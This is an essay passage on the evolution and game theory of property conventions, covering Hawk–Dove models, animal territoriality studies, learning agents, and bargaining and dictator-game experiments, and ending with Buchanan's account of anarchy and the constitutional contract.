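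### Hawks, Doves and owners

The usual starting point is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth V, which we can measure in extra offspring. A Hawk fights for the prize. A Dove makes a display but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser bears a cost of C. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize peacefully. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, gives the average payoffs:

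| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Let V be 4 and C be 6. Two Hawks then average −1 each, two Doves average 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. A single Hawk among Doves would get 4 while the Doves average 2, so Hawks would spread. A single Dove among Hawks would get 0 while the Hawks average −1, so Doves would spread. The population settles when two-thirds of its members play Hawk, which is V/C. Both strategies then average about 0.67, and four meetings in nine end in a fight.

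In 1976, John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker extended the game so that both animals can see which of them is the owner. An animal that follows the Bourgeois strategy plays Hawk when it is the owner and Dove when it is the intruder. In *Asymmetric games* (1982), Maynard Smith assumes that both animals know their roles for certain and that ownership affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight.

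Suppose that everyone else is Bourgeois and that an animal is the owner in half of its meetings.

- A Bourgeois gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2.
- A Hawk gets 4 as owner and −1 as intruder, an average of 1.5.
- A Dove gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1.

Bourgeois is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that when almost everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. In that population, a Hawk's average payoff minus a Bourgeois's is (V − C)/4, so the Hawk does worse whenever V is below C. If the prize were worth 8 instead of 4, a Hawk would average 4.5 and a Bourgeois 4.

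Ownership works here like the traffic light at the crossroads. An owner who expects the intruder to play Dove gets 4 by playing Hawk and 2 by playing Dove. An intruder who expects the owner to play Hawk gets 0 by playing Dove and −1 by playing Hawk. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this pattern is a correlated equilibrium with ownership as the signal. Nobody has to agree to the rule, enforce it or understand it. The animals average 2 instead of 0.67 because the rule prevents fights.

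### Why owners and not intruders?

The reverse convention would work just as well, as it would with the colours of a traffic light. Under it, owners play Dove and intruders play Hawk, so an owner always leaves when an intruder turns up. The table shows each strategy's payoff in a population that follows one rule or the other.

| | Among Bourgeois | Among followers of the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
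| Bourgeois | 2 | 0.5 |
| Opposite rule | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hawk | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 1 |

The opposite rule is stable under the same condition, that V is below C. A rule based on any visible difference would also work, such as one Kokko and colleagues suggest, in which whichever animal is facing the sun gives way. The model explains why animals might have some convention for avoiding fights, but not why the convention favours owners.

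This problem is more serious for some boundaries than for others. *Privatization and property in biology* describes property as an extension of organisms' control over their own bodies to outside resources. "Intruders win" is a workable rule for territories because a territory can pass from one animal to another. But an animal can't swap its body for another's, so it is hard to see what the rule would mean for bodies.

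According to Kokko and colleagues, Maynard Smith's own answer for territories was that under the opposite rule, where owners give way to intruders, every new owner would soon meet another intruder and have to leave. Animals would spend their lives moving instead of breeding.

This makes the rule wasteful, but it can still be stable, because an owner who refuses to leave faces an intruder that is ready to fight, and averages −1. The rule breaks down only if moving in stops being worthwhile. Suppose a territory is worth 4 to an animal that keeps it for good, but the next intruder comes so soon that each holder gets only 1. If settling in reduces that gain by 2, intruders do better to leave the territory alone. If it reduces the gain by 0.5, the swapping can go on. In more formal models of repeated meetings, the rule also fails when rivals meet often and fights do enough harm, but not in every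 case.

A second possibility is that animals are sometimes unsure who owns what, for example because the owner has been away feeding. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* examines what happens when some intruders believe they are owners. Such mistakes widen the range of conditions in which Bourgeois is stable, but they do not seem to fully explain why the opposite rule is so rare.

Numbers might also favour possessors, since a thing usually has one possessor and many non-possessors. If possessors fight and others yield, only one party claims the prize. But if the possessor yields and three others want it, those three still have to settle who gets it. If all three fight, and one gains 4 while the other two lose 6 each, their average payoff is about −2.67. In models where players occasionally make mistakes, the convention that favours the single possessor prevails in the long run if fighting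 does a lot of harm, while the one that favours the more numerous side prevails if it does little. This account fits human disputes over modest possessions better than a meeting between one owner and one intruder.

### Owners who care more

Perhaps owners win because they want the thing more. Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, model this by separating how much a thing adds to someone's reproductive success from how much that person wants it. In their basic model, one person has caught or made something, and an interloper tries to take part of it. Each gets a share in proportion to their effort, and natural selection shapes how much people in each role want it.

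People fight harder for things they value more. In this model, a producer who values the output four times as much as the interloper does puts in twice the effort and keeps two-thirds of the output. Eswaran and Neary show that selection leads producers to value the output more than interlopers do. Selection also leads possessors who have produced nothing to value the thing more than intruders do, provided that possession gives them some advantage in keeping it. The model has no equilibrium in which intruders are more determined.

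They also discuss Herbert Gintis's 2007 paper "The Evolution of Private Property", which links the Bourgeois strategy to the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. But they point out that owners and intruders put in equal effort in his model. Gintis also argued that populations that respect owners earn more on average than populations that follow the opposite rule, and so will displace them. In our example, populations following either rule earn 2 on average, so the argument works only if something is also lost when property changes hands.

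Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, show how small differences in how fiercely owners defend could grow. If thieves can find out which owners are fiercer, they benefit from avoiding them. Owners then benefit from being fierce, even where a fight would recover little or nothing of what the thief took, so fierceness in owners and caution in intruders increase together.

These explanations favour owners, but under them respect for ownership is no longer an arbitrary convention. Intruders yield because the owner will fight harder. If that is why boundaries hold, an intruder with an unusually strong desire for what lies on the other side has less reason to respect the boundary.

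### Animals with nothing to lose

The simple Hawk–Dove model treats V (the value of the resource) and C (the loss from injury) as fixed. Grafen objected that both depend on what the rest of the population does. An animal that loses a fight may lose the offspring it would have had later. Where everyone respects ownership and vacant territories are rare, an animal without a territory can expect few later offspring, so it loses little even if it dies fighting.

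Suppose that a territory would add 4 offspring, and that an animal that always retreats can expect only 0.5 in the rest of its life. If losing a fight is fatal, C is 0.5, and the animal gains (4 − 0.5)/2, or 1.75, by fighting instead of retreating. Respect for ownership therefore undermines itself, because it makes a territory more valuable by letting the winner keep it longer, and it leaves animals without one with less to lose.

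Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It requires that territories last for some time, that animals need a territory to reproduce, and that vacancies are rare. It also applies to any rule under which some animals always lose, such as a rule that the larger adult wins. It does not apply to a rule that the older animal wins, because young animals that survive will be old one day. Grafen concludes that ownership by itself can settle only disputes that are not very important to the animals.

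Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that the Bourgeois strategy, which he calls Possessor, is stable however few territories there are. With one territory for every ten animals, an animal is the owner in about 9 per cent of its encounters. With our figures, a Possessor then averages 0.36 and a Hawk −0.55. But Yee keeps the cost of fighting fixed and gives every animal the same chance of being an owner, so no animal becomes desperate. He also leaves out the opposite rule, which is why Possessor is the only stable strategy.

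Grafen's argument fits some of the most violent animals, such as newly emerged honeybee queens. At most one of them can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give this example and regard poor prospects after the current contest as characteristic of dangerous fights in nature.

By this argument, a norm of respecting boundaries is probably weakest among people who have little within their own. If A has a farm and B has no land and no hope of any, B gains almost nothing from a general rule that everyone stays off other people's land. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems hold property relies on similar reasoning, because an owner has something to lose.

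### Letting the population respond

Kokko and colleagues agreed that V and C should change with behaviour, but noticed that desperation raises the stakes as much for an owner who might lose a territory as for an intruder who might gain one. Desperation alone therefore can't explain why the two behave differently.

Their model follows a population of owners and "floaters", animals that have no territory. Owners breed at a steady rate. Floaters move into territories whose owners have died, and also visit occupied ones. Each animal has a probability of fighting as an owner and a probability of fighting as a floater. If both fight, each wins half the time, and the loser may die.

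When floaters become more aggressive, more of them die. A floater that waits then has fewer rivals for the next vacancy, so patience becomes more rewarding. With fewer floaters, owners also face fewer challenges, which makes a territory more valuable and more worth defending.

The model has four possible end points:

- everyone always fights;
- owners fight and floaters always yield;
- owners fight and floaters challenge them some of the time;
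- owners yield and floaters take over.

A population in which nobody ever fights is not stable. Wherever full respect for owners is stable, the opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders, is stable too, so stability still does not favor one rule over the other.

Kokko and colleagues then asked which end point evolution would reach if everyone fought at the start. They ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and search speeds. In 592 runs the population evolved full or partial respect for owners, in 398 it went on fighting, and in only 10 did it adopt the opposite rule. In those 10 runs, owners died from causes other than fighting at 44 times the rate of floaters, on average.

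This is the best answer to the puzzle among those that give owners no initial advantage. It depends on the starting point, although universal fighting is a plausible one for animals that have not yet evolved respect for owners. The random combinations don't reflect how common each set of conditions is in nature, so the model doesn't predict that about 59 per cent of species respect ownership.

Partial respect may be the most realistic outcome. In one example, floaters challenge owners in about 40 per cent of encounters. When some animals are stronger than others, the figure falls to about 23 per cent, because strong animals accumulate as owners and a floater is less likely to win.

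### Butterflies, spiders and lizards

Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In a field experiment published in 1978, Davies netted the owner of a patch, let another male take it over, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, after a brief contest. The loser had owned the same patch minutes earlier, so current ownership seemed to decide the contest rather than fighting ability.

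Later work did not confirm this. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which an owner left its patch for a while, another male moved in, and the original owner usually won it back. Capture may have unsettled the males in Davies's experiment. In a cage experiment, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win.

Kokko and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kemp and Wiklund in 2004, which suggested that naturally aggressive males accumulate among territory owners. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* supports this interpretation. More active males were more likely to win contests, while age and body form made little difference.

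Grafen thought this butterfly might be one of the few animals for which the Bourgeois strategy works, because patches of sunlight soon move, new ones keep appearing, and males can probably mate elsewhere. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) confirmed that males can mate elsewhere, using a large enclosure with one patch. The resident male got about twice as many matings as the non-resident. A patch is therefore valuable, but a male without one can still mate and is far from desperate.

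Larry Gilbert tested another butterfly, the swallowtail, whose males wait for females on hilltops. Yee recounts that Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on the other's days. After two weeks, each chased away all other males, which left with little resistance. When Gilbert released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other. Each apparently behaved as the owner, as the Bourgeois strategy predicts. However, a virus killed the butterflies before Gilbert finished the study, and he never published it.

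The opposite rule, under which intruders attack and residents retreat, is very rare. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species that systematically follow it, a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, and a fish called the goldeye, which researchers had observed in captivity. They note that other biologists have questioned the spider report.

In many species, owners clearly have some advantage besides ownership. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes submissive male crickets that became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter, and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect appeared after two minutes of occupancy, peaked after 15, and declined within 15 minutes of the cricket losing the shelter. This is what we would expect if possession makes an animal more willing to fight.

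*The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports similar evidence from lizards. Residents tended to win even against larger intruders, but the contests often turned into wrestling. If residency had been an agreed signal, the intruders would have left before the wrestling began.

No single physical advantage explains all of this. According to *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, a review of butterfly contests, owners are larger than intruders in some species, smaller in at least one, and no different in others. Leimar and McNamara think owners mostly win because they are better fighters or put a higher value on winning.

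Kokko and colleagues reply that such advantages could strengthen a convention that already exists. They also think biologists miss much of the evidence for conventions, because most studies record who wins fights and not how often intruders decline to fight. One researcher studying cichlid fish left out the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder simply retreated.

Grafen had warned of the opposite error, because an intruder that leaves quickly may only have been checking whether the territory was vacant, or looking for a weak owner to fight later. To tell the two explanations apart, biologists would need to know what intruders were trying to do. The animal evidence is therefore much stronger for a widespread owner advantage than for pure convention as its cause.

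It would be hard to find out where such a convention came from by studying people, because they have lived with property all their lives. Suppose participants in an experiment controlled avatars that could gather and fight over virtual food worth real money. If first arrivals usually kept their food when fights caused large losses, but not when they caused small ones, this would fit the idea that people use ownership to avoid damaging fights. But the experiment would be better evidence about when people apply an ownership rule than about its origin.

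### Do learning agents come to respect ownership?

Simulated agents that learn by trial and error have no such background. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), Foley, Forber and colleagues had agents visit one another and play Hawk or Dove. Each agent learned separately how to behave as a host and as a visitor, by repeating whatever had earned high payoffs. When visits were random and the payoffs were the same for hosts and visitors, about half of the populations learned to favour hosts and the other half visitors.

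When agents could also learn whom to visit, the rule that favours visitors became by far the most common. Agents returned to hosts that gave way and learned to be aggressive towards them, while hosts could not control who visited. The result held in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents, and often even when the payoffs favoured respect for hosts. Foley and colleagues conclude that ownership norms are probably not mainly a matter of convention.

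They compare the agents' behaviour to the customs of hosts and guests. A host that gives way here loses the better share of one encounter but keeps its home, much as a person might offer a guest the best chair without handing over the house. The simulations therefore show that a modest change in who meets whom can reverse the usual convention, but not that learning agents would give up territory.

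Other learning agents have settled conflicts without using ownership. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents had to cross a space without colliding. The agent that happened to find its target first learned to go straight there, and the other learned to step aside. These roles were fixed, so the same agent would always yield. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), populations playing Hawk–Dove split into one group inclined to play Hawk and another inclined to play Dove.

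Dominance can become a convention too. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that agents invented and enforced rankings like those of chickens and mice, and passed them on to new populations. A ranking prevents fights as ownership does, but the higher-ranking agent wins wherever two agents meet, so a low-ranking agent has no protected place of its own.

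*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a simulated foraging world in which something closer to property appeared. Four agents gathered two kinds of food by day and waited around a campfire at night. They got more reward for eating both kinds together, but each usually collected only one. After about 55,000 rounds of training, they began to trade. Two neighbours would each put down half a unit of food, swap places, and pick up what the other had left.

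The agents learned to avoid being cheated by their trading partners, but they did not always learn to stop a third agent from taking the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to "tolerated theft" in nature, where an animal with plenty lets others take some because defending it isn't worthwhile. The rules of the world prevented agents from taking food that another was carrying, but not food on the ground. Trade developed from this physical protection, and the agents did not develop a reliable convention to protect food on the ground.

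Language models are different again because they learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about property. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the norms of such agents cannot be predicted from payoffs alone, since their training and instructions also affect what they treat as important. In one experiment it describes, researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated and punished those that tried to punish cheating.

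A convention about ownership also works only if both sides agree on who the owner is. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 disputes to 108 people in China and 24 language-model configurations, and asked them to divide 100 points among the claimants. On average, a model's answers were about as close to a person's as two people's answers were to each other.

In some disputes, though, models and people disagreed. In one, somebody uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and a second person later finds and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the second finder. One group of models gave the second finder about 70 points, and the other gave only about 40. If a person and an AI agent were the two finders, each might think it was the owner, and a rule that owners stand firm would then cause a fight instead of preventing one.

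## Do people bargain from what they own or have earned?

Neither finder of the amber had worked for it. In most disputes over property, people can say that they made the thing, paid for it or won it. Economists test how much such claims matter by putting people in the same bargaining position and letting only some of them earn it.

How someone acquired a position should not matter if people bargain from existing boundaries. If they instead bargain from what they think each party deserves, a boundary set by luck or force may give little advantage to the person it favors.

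### Twelve dollars by luck or by skill

Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, followed up their 1982 experiment on equal splits. In the 1982 experiment, a coin toss made one person in each pair the controller, who could take $12 alone and leave the other with nothing. If the two agreed, they would get $14 between them. The disagreement point was (12, 0), so the Nash solution gives the controller $13. But *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) reports that all 12 pairs split the money evenly, which left each controller with $5 less than they could have taken alone.

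In the 1985 study, the two people first played Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. The winner became the controller, and the instructions said the winner had earned this right. Only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and controllers took $12.52 on average. If that average covers all 22 pairs, the controllers who did not split evenly took about $13.75 each, which is more than they would get under Nash's formula.

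A $12 fallback should raise the controller's share from $7 to $13. It had no effect after the coin toss and about 92 per cent of the predicted effect after the contest. The experimenters guaranteed the $12 in both studies, so even a fully secure fallback can evidently fail to affect the deal if its owner does not feel entitled to use it. Critch's three tests cover what protects a fallback, but not whether the parties think it is deserved.

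The second study changed two things at once, since controllers won a game and were also told that they had earned their position. Hoffman and colleagues say that this "moral authority" was crucial to the treatment, but they admit that participants could take the instruction as a hint about how the experimenter wanted them to behave. Two other teams got essentially the same results in the 1980s with different methods, although one found that people with earned positions still cared somewhat about a fair outcome.

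Earning a fallback does not always have such a strong effect. The Aberdeen participants had also earned their fallbacks, but on average they still gained less from a good one than Nash's formula predicts.

### Earning the right to make an offer

Most of the later evidence comes from two simpler games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the first player's division is final.

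The most common offer in an ultimatum game is half. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the other player would accept it. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that experimenters had encouraged equal offers by assigning roles at random, which people may see as a sign that they are supposed to treat each other fairly.

The researchers had 12 people at a time answer ten questions about current events. The six with the best scores earned the right to be proposers, and the highest scorer played with the person who came seventh. Other participants received their roles without a contest. The researchers also varied the description of the task. Some pairs heard that they had $10 to divide, while in others the proposer was a seller naming a price to a buyer.

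When proposers dividing $10 had not earned their role, more than 85 per cent offered $4 or more. When they had earned it through a quiz and the task was described as buying and selling, fewer than 45 per cent did. Describing the task as a sale significantly lowered offers by itself, so the quiz does not explain the whole difference. When the task was already described as a sale, adding the quiz made no statistically significant difference.

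Lower offers from proposers who earned their role do not prove that these proposers felt entitled to more. Suppose A proposes how to split $10 with B, who is sure to accept $5. B accepts $3 half the time if A became the proposer by luck, but 90% of the time if A earned the role. By offering $3, A can expect $3.50 in the first case and $6.30 in the second, compared with a certain $5 from offering $5. A selfish A would then offer $5 in the first case and $3 in the second, only because B is more likely to accept $3 when A earned the role.

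*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994) reported that people make lower ultimatum offers when they have earned the right to propose, and for years researchers took this entitlement effect for granted. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three later experiments, two in a laboratory and one online, that failed to reproduce it with more than 1,250 participants in total. Some of the original conditions had only 24 pairs, so the later evidence should count for more, and it is unsafe to claim that the effect exists. This result does not carry over directly to Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers, because they had $12 of their own to fall back on, while a proposer whose ultimatum offer is refused gets nothing.

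### Keeping what you worked for

Dictators do not have to worry about rejection, so their choices are better evidence of what they think is right, or at least of how they want to look. The quiz did make a significant difference to how much they gave. When Hoffman and colleagues combined it with the language of buying and selling, 4 per cent of dictators gave $4 and none gave $5. In ordinary dictator games, about 20 per cent give $4 or more.

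The experimenters then made the choice completely private. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, took as many of the ten $1 bills as they liked, and replaced them with slips of blank paper so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. Two of the 14 envelopes contained only blank paper from the start, so when a recipient got no money, neither the recipient nor the experimenters could tell whether a dictator had kept it.

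Two-thirds of these dictators gave nothing, and only 4 of 36 gave $3 or more, although none of them had earned anything. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that most generosity in these games comes from concern about what other people will think. They quote the ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who found a year's earnings in fox skins hanging in the open beside empty Arctic cabins. The skins were safe because so few people lived there that a thief had little chance of going unnoticed.

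Some people share money in dictator games even when their choice is completely anonymous. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) cites an earlier study in which about 40 per cent did so. When Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom had dictators earn the money first and then choose anonymously, almost all kept everything.

*Ownership Intuitions and their Effects on Allocations in the Dictator Game* suggests a reason. Its participants read about a ritual in which an old man, who stands for the experimenter, gives someone an endowment to share with another person. Participants mostly said the old man would own the endowment if something interrupted the ritual, except when the person dividing it had worked for it. A dictator who gives away an unearned $3 may therefore feel more like they are passing on someone else's money than giving away their own.

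A fair procedure does not seem to create ownership in the same way. In *Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game*, Schurter and Wilson (2009) assigned the dictator's role in four ways, which differed in whether everyone had an equal chance of getting it and whether the person who got it had shown more merit. A coin toss, for example, gives both people an equal chance but makes neither more deserving. They conclude that justice, but not fairness, legitimises property in this game. This fits Hoffman and Spitzer's finding that controllers who had won a fair coin toss did not act as if the $12 was theirs.

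However, a dictator who keeps earned money is respecting their own claim, and a purely selfish person would do the same. To test whether people respect boundaries, an experiment has to give them the chance to take somebody else's money.

### Claims on money that has gone

A past claim can also affect a negotiation after it can no longer be enforced. In a 2005 experiment by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl, people earned claims to shares of a sum of money, but the sum then turned out to be too small to pay both claims in full. Each pair bargained freely over what was left and got nothing if they failed to agree, so the claims did not affect the disagreement point. The claims still influenced opening offers, concessions, the length of the talks and the final terms.

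Suppose that A and B expect a joint harvest of 24, and that their work has earned A a claim to 16 and B a claim to 8. Hail then reduces the harvest to 18, which will rot if they cannot agree on how to divide it. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution gives them 9 each. Dividing the harvest in proportion to their claims would give A 12 and B 6. If A gets between 9 and 12, the earlier claims have moved the settlement towards the proportional division, even though A could not have enforced its claim.

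Here a claim works more like Schelling's river than like a fallback. Old frontiers can do the same after they have stopped protecting anyone.

People can disagree about how much they earned, which makes earned claims a less clear basis for dividing something than a river. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, participants took a quiz and then had ten minutes to agree on a division, and neither received anything if they did not agree. Negotiations broke down 15 per cent of the time after an easy quiz and 4 per cent of the time after a hard one. An easy quiz can leave both people believing that they did better than the other. If each thinks they contributed 60 per cent of the work, their claims add up to more than there is to share.

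Even the harvest of 18 can be divided by claims in more than one natural way. A and B could instead bear equal losses of 3, which would give them 13 and 5.

### When dictators can take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator $5 more. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra $5. In two other versions, the dictator could also take up to $1 or up to $5 from the other player. In a final version, both players first earned their money in a 30-minute task that involved sorting mail for a charity. The dictator earned $10 and the other player $5. Nobody took part in more than one version.

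| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Median choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only give | 24 | 71% | Give $1.00 | Give $1.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | Neither | Give $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Take $4.50 | Take $2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | Neither | Take $1.00 |

Most of this giving disappeared when taking became possible, even though someone who gives $1 because they care about how much the other person ends up with should still give it. List suggests that people infer what is expected of them from the options they have. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice if you can only give, but if you can also take, you can leave the other person's money alone and feel that you have behaved decently.

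In *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008), letting people take a partner's money likewise reversed their generosity. Bardsley thinks ordinary dictator games may create the generosity they seem to measure, or that people judge each option by comparing it with the others on offer.

The last two rows of the table matter most for boundaries. In both, the other person had $5, and the dictator had the same power to take it. When the experimenter had given the other person the money, at least half of the dictators took $4.50 or more. When the other person had worked for it, 13 of the 47 dictators took some of it, and 31 neither gave nor took.

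People therefore seem much more willing to respect an earned claim than a line an experimenter has just drawn. The dictators were content to leave the other person's earnings alone. They were not trying to make things equal, because they had received twice as much for the same work and only three gave any of it away.

The comparison is imperfect because the dictators in the last row had also earned their own money, so some may have felt less need to take more. The boundary around the unearned $5 was also very weak, since its owner had held the money for only a few minutes and many participants may have thought it still belonged to the experimenter. The games do not test whether people respect long possession, such as a family's claim to land it has occupied for a century, even if no living member earned it. They provide even less evidence about respect for a person's body, which nobody earns.

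Nearly twice as many dictators also took all they could when the limit was $5 as when it was $1. List describes this in terms of a moral cost. If taking any amount feels equally wrong, more people will put up with that feeling for $5 than for $1. Even so, some dictators who could have taken $5 of unearned money did not take it all. The experiment cannot show what would happen with $5,000, since taking that much might also feel more wrong.

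### Laboratory villages without police

In a dictator game, one person makes a single choice. Several other experiments put people in a small economy where they could steal from one another repeatedly and nobody enforced property rights. Participants produced red and blue items on a computer and earned cash for the items in their own "house" when time ran out, according to the instructions quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Social norms are necessary but not sufficient*. They could earn more by specialising and trading.

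At first, participants could only move items to other people. Then the researchers let them move items away from other people too. In the interview *Property Species*, the economist Bart Wilson recalls items flying all over the screen, players yelling at each other, and a lot of theft and poverty. People established rules about who could say that something was theirs in only a small minority of sessions, perhaps one in six.

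The instructions never mentioned stealing, but players used the word in their chat messages. They evidently knew where the boundaries were and what crossing them meant, but theft still occurred. Some players may have thought that anything the software allowed was part of the game.

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, studied what the successful groups had in common. Their members organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everybody would be better off without theft, and then acted in a way that made their commitment believable. The researchers agree with the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1740 that property is a convention.

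In some sessions, Kimbrough and colleagues also offered private means of protection, which on average tended to make the results worse. Perhaps people who can guard their own goods put less effort into persuading their neighbours not to steal. Critch's first test looks for the opposite result, that stronger protection helps.

*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) reports that in 5 of 6 sessions, people made property work by developing a convention of "mutual taking". Instead of handing over a red item and receiving a blue one, each person let the other take what they needed. Because each consented to the other's taking, they were respecting each other's boundaries by Critch's definition, even though the movement of goods alone might look like two thefts.

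Kimbrough had tried to predict the results with simulated agents that learned by trial and error and reciprocated good treatment. The agents behaved as people did when property was secure, but they did not develop mutual taking, because people had invented a convention that was not among the agents' options. When Kimbrough added it, the agents adopted it too.

Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, found a similar change over time. Their participants had good and bad periods at different times, and could give resources, try to take them, or resist such attempts at a loss to both sides. Many began by trying to take from others. They gradually moved to giving when they had plenty and receiving when they did not, though the instructions had not suggested this.

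However, a period without enforced property rights can have lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, people in three separate villages could obtain one good only through long-distance trade. Those with a history of unenforced property were worse at building the personal relationships that this trade required.

In these economies, people often took from each other first and had to learn or negotiate respect for property. This fits the idea that, where a boundary is weak, leaving each other alone is itself a kind of agreement. It fits less well with the view that strangers who have no agreement will fall back on existing boundaries.

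People can also strike efficient bargains without secure property. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who owns what at the start, provided that several conditions hold, including perfect property rights. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, tested whether this condition is necessary and found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. The poverty in Wilson's sessions is consistent with this result because those players had to produce items before they could trade, and they had little reason to make red items that others could take.

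### Outside the laboratory

Many of these experiments involve small sums, and even a dictator has power over the other person for only a few minutes. Afterward, both return to a society with police and courts. Gantner and Oexl (2023) note that business partners who deal with each other repeatedly are unlikely to leave a contributor with nothing. In a single decision, though, those who control the outcome could ignore what others have earned, unless norms of fairness are strong enough to restrain them. List's experiment gives some reason to hope they are, since most dictators left earned money alone when its owner could do nothing to stop them, though more than a quarter did not, even with only $5 at stake.

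Many of the participants were also university students, often in the United States, and people elsewhere may care less about who earned what. Jakiela quotes the economist Jean-Philippe Platteau's view that the rich in some poor rural communities are expected to share their income. If this applies however they got the income, a successful farmer there could not use hard work to justify keeping more, as a student in Maryland might.

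Institutions can also change how people treat property. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) studied a land reform in Benin in which the government gave people in randomly selected villages formal rights to their plots. The researchers later had villagers play a game in which they could take money from an anonymous stranger in another village. People in the reformed villages took about 12 per cent less than people elsewhere.

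Nothing in the game enforced the stranger's claim, so people seem to have carried over a habit from ordinary life. The difference came mainly from people who owned land covered by the reform and could reach the formal legal system relatively easily. This is what one would expect from Grafen's argument about desperate animals. The respect for strangers' money therefore followed legal protection, and the experiment does not show how long it would last without that protection.

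## Should bargaining start from what each could seize or from what each holds without harming others?

The villagers in Benin had a government to register their plots, but philosophers who explain rights as the result of a contract have to say what people held before any government or contract existed. They call this situation the state of nature or the initial bargaining position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bargaining theorists call it the "no agreement position", or disagreement point.

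The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier both tried to show how self-interested people could agree on a system of rights through bargaining. Buchanan started the bargaining from what each person could take and defend, while Gauthier started it from what each would hold if nobody had gained by making others worse off.

### Disarming from where the fighting stopped

In the early 1970s, Buchanan and several colleagues wrote papers on how people would behave without a government. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) quotes him recalling that he never took part so fully in a shared research effort before or since. He published his own book on the subject, *The Limits of Liberty*, in 1975.

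Buchanan imagines two people who each receive some of a scarce good without working for it. Neither has a right to any of it, so each spends effort taking from the other and guarding what they have. They increase this effort until the gain from a little more would only make up for the extra effort. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. In 1974, Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer published a mathematical model of such an anarchy, in which the struggle settles into a Nash equilibrium.

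We can work out a natural distribution for the two neighbours. This time, let B be the better farmer, who grows 12 a year to A's 6, and let A be the better fighter. They fight over the whole 18. If A puts in effort x and B puts in effort y, both measured in units of harvest, A captures a share of

2x/(2x + y)

and B gets the rest. A unit of A's effort therefore counts for twice as much as a unit of B's. In equilibrium each spends 4. A captures 12 and B keeps 6, which leaves them with 8 and 2 after the cost of fighting.

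If they stop fighting and split the saving of 8 equally, A gets 12 and B gets 6. B must therefore hand over half of its crop every year. Buchanan calls this first agreement the constitutional contract, and trade comes after it. If the neighbours could grow 24 by working together, they would split the extra 6 equally, giving A 15 and B 9.

A would not agree to a rule that each keeps its own crop, because A gets 8 from fighting and only 6 under the rule. If B also paid A between 2 and 10 a year, both would be better off than fighting, and Buchanan leaves the exact terms to their skill in bargaining. In his own diagram of such a case, the raider is also the less productive party, so the payment goes from the richer to the poorer. The natural distribution can therefore justify payments to poor people who might otherwise steal.

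Starting from what each side could seize can also justify much worse arrangements. Buchanan accepts that if one side is strong enough, the disarmament agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong in return for slightly more than they could keep by resisting.

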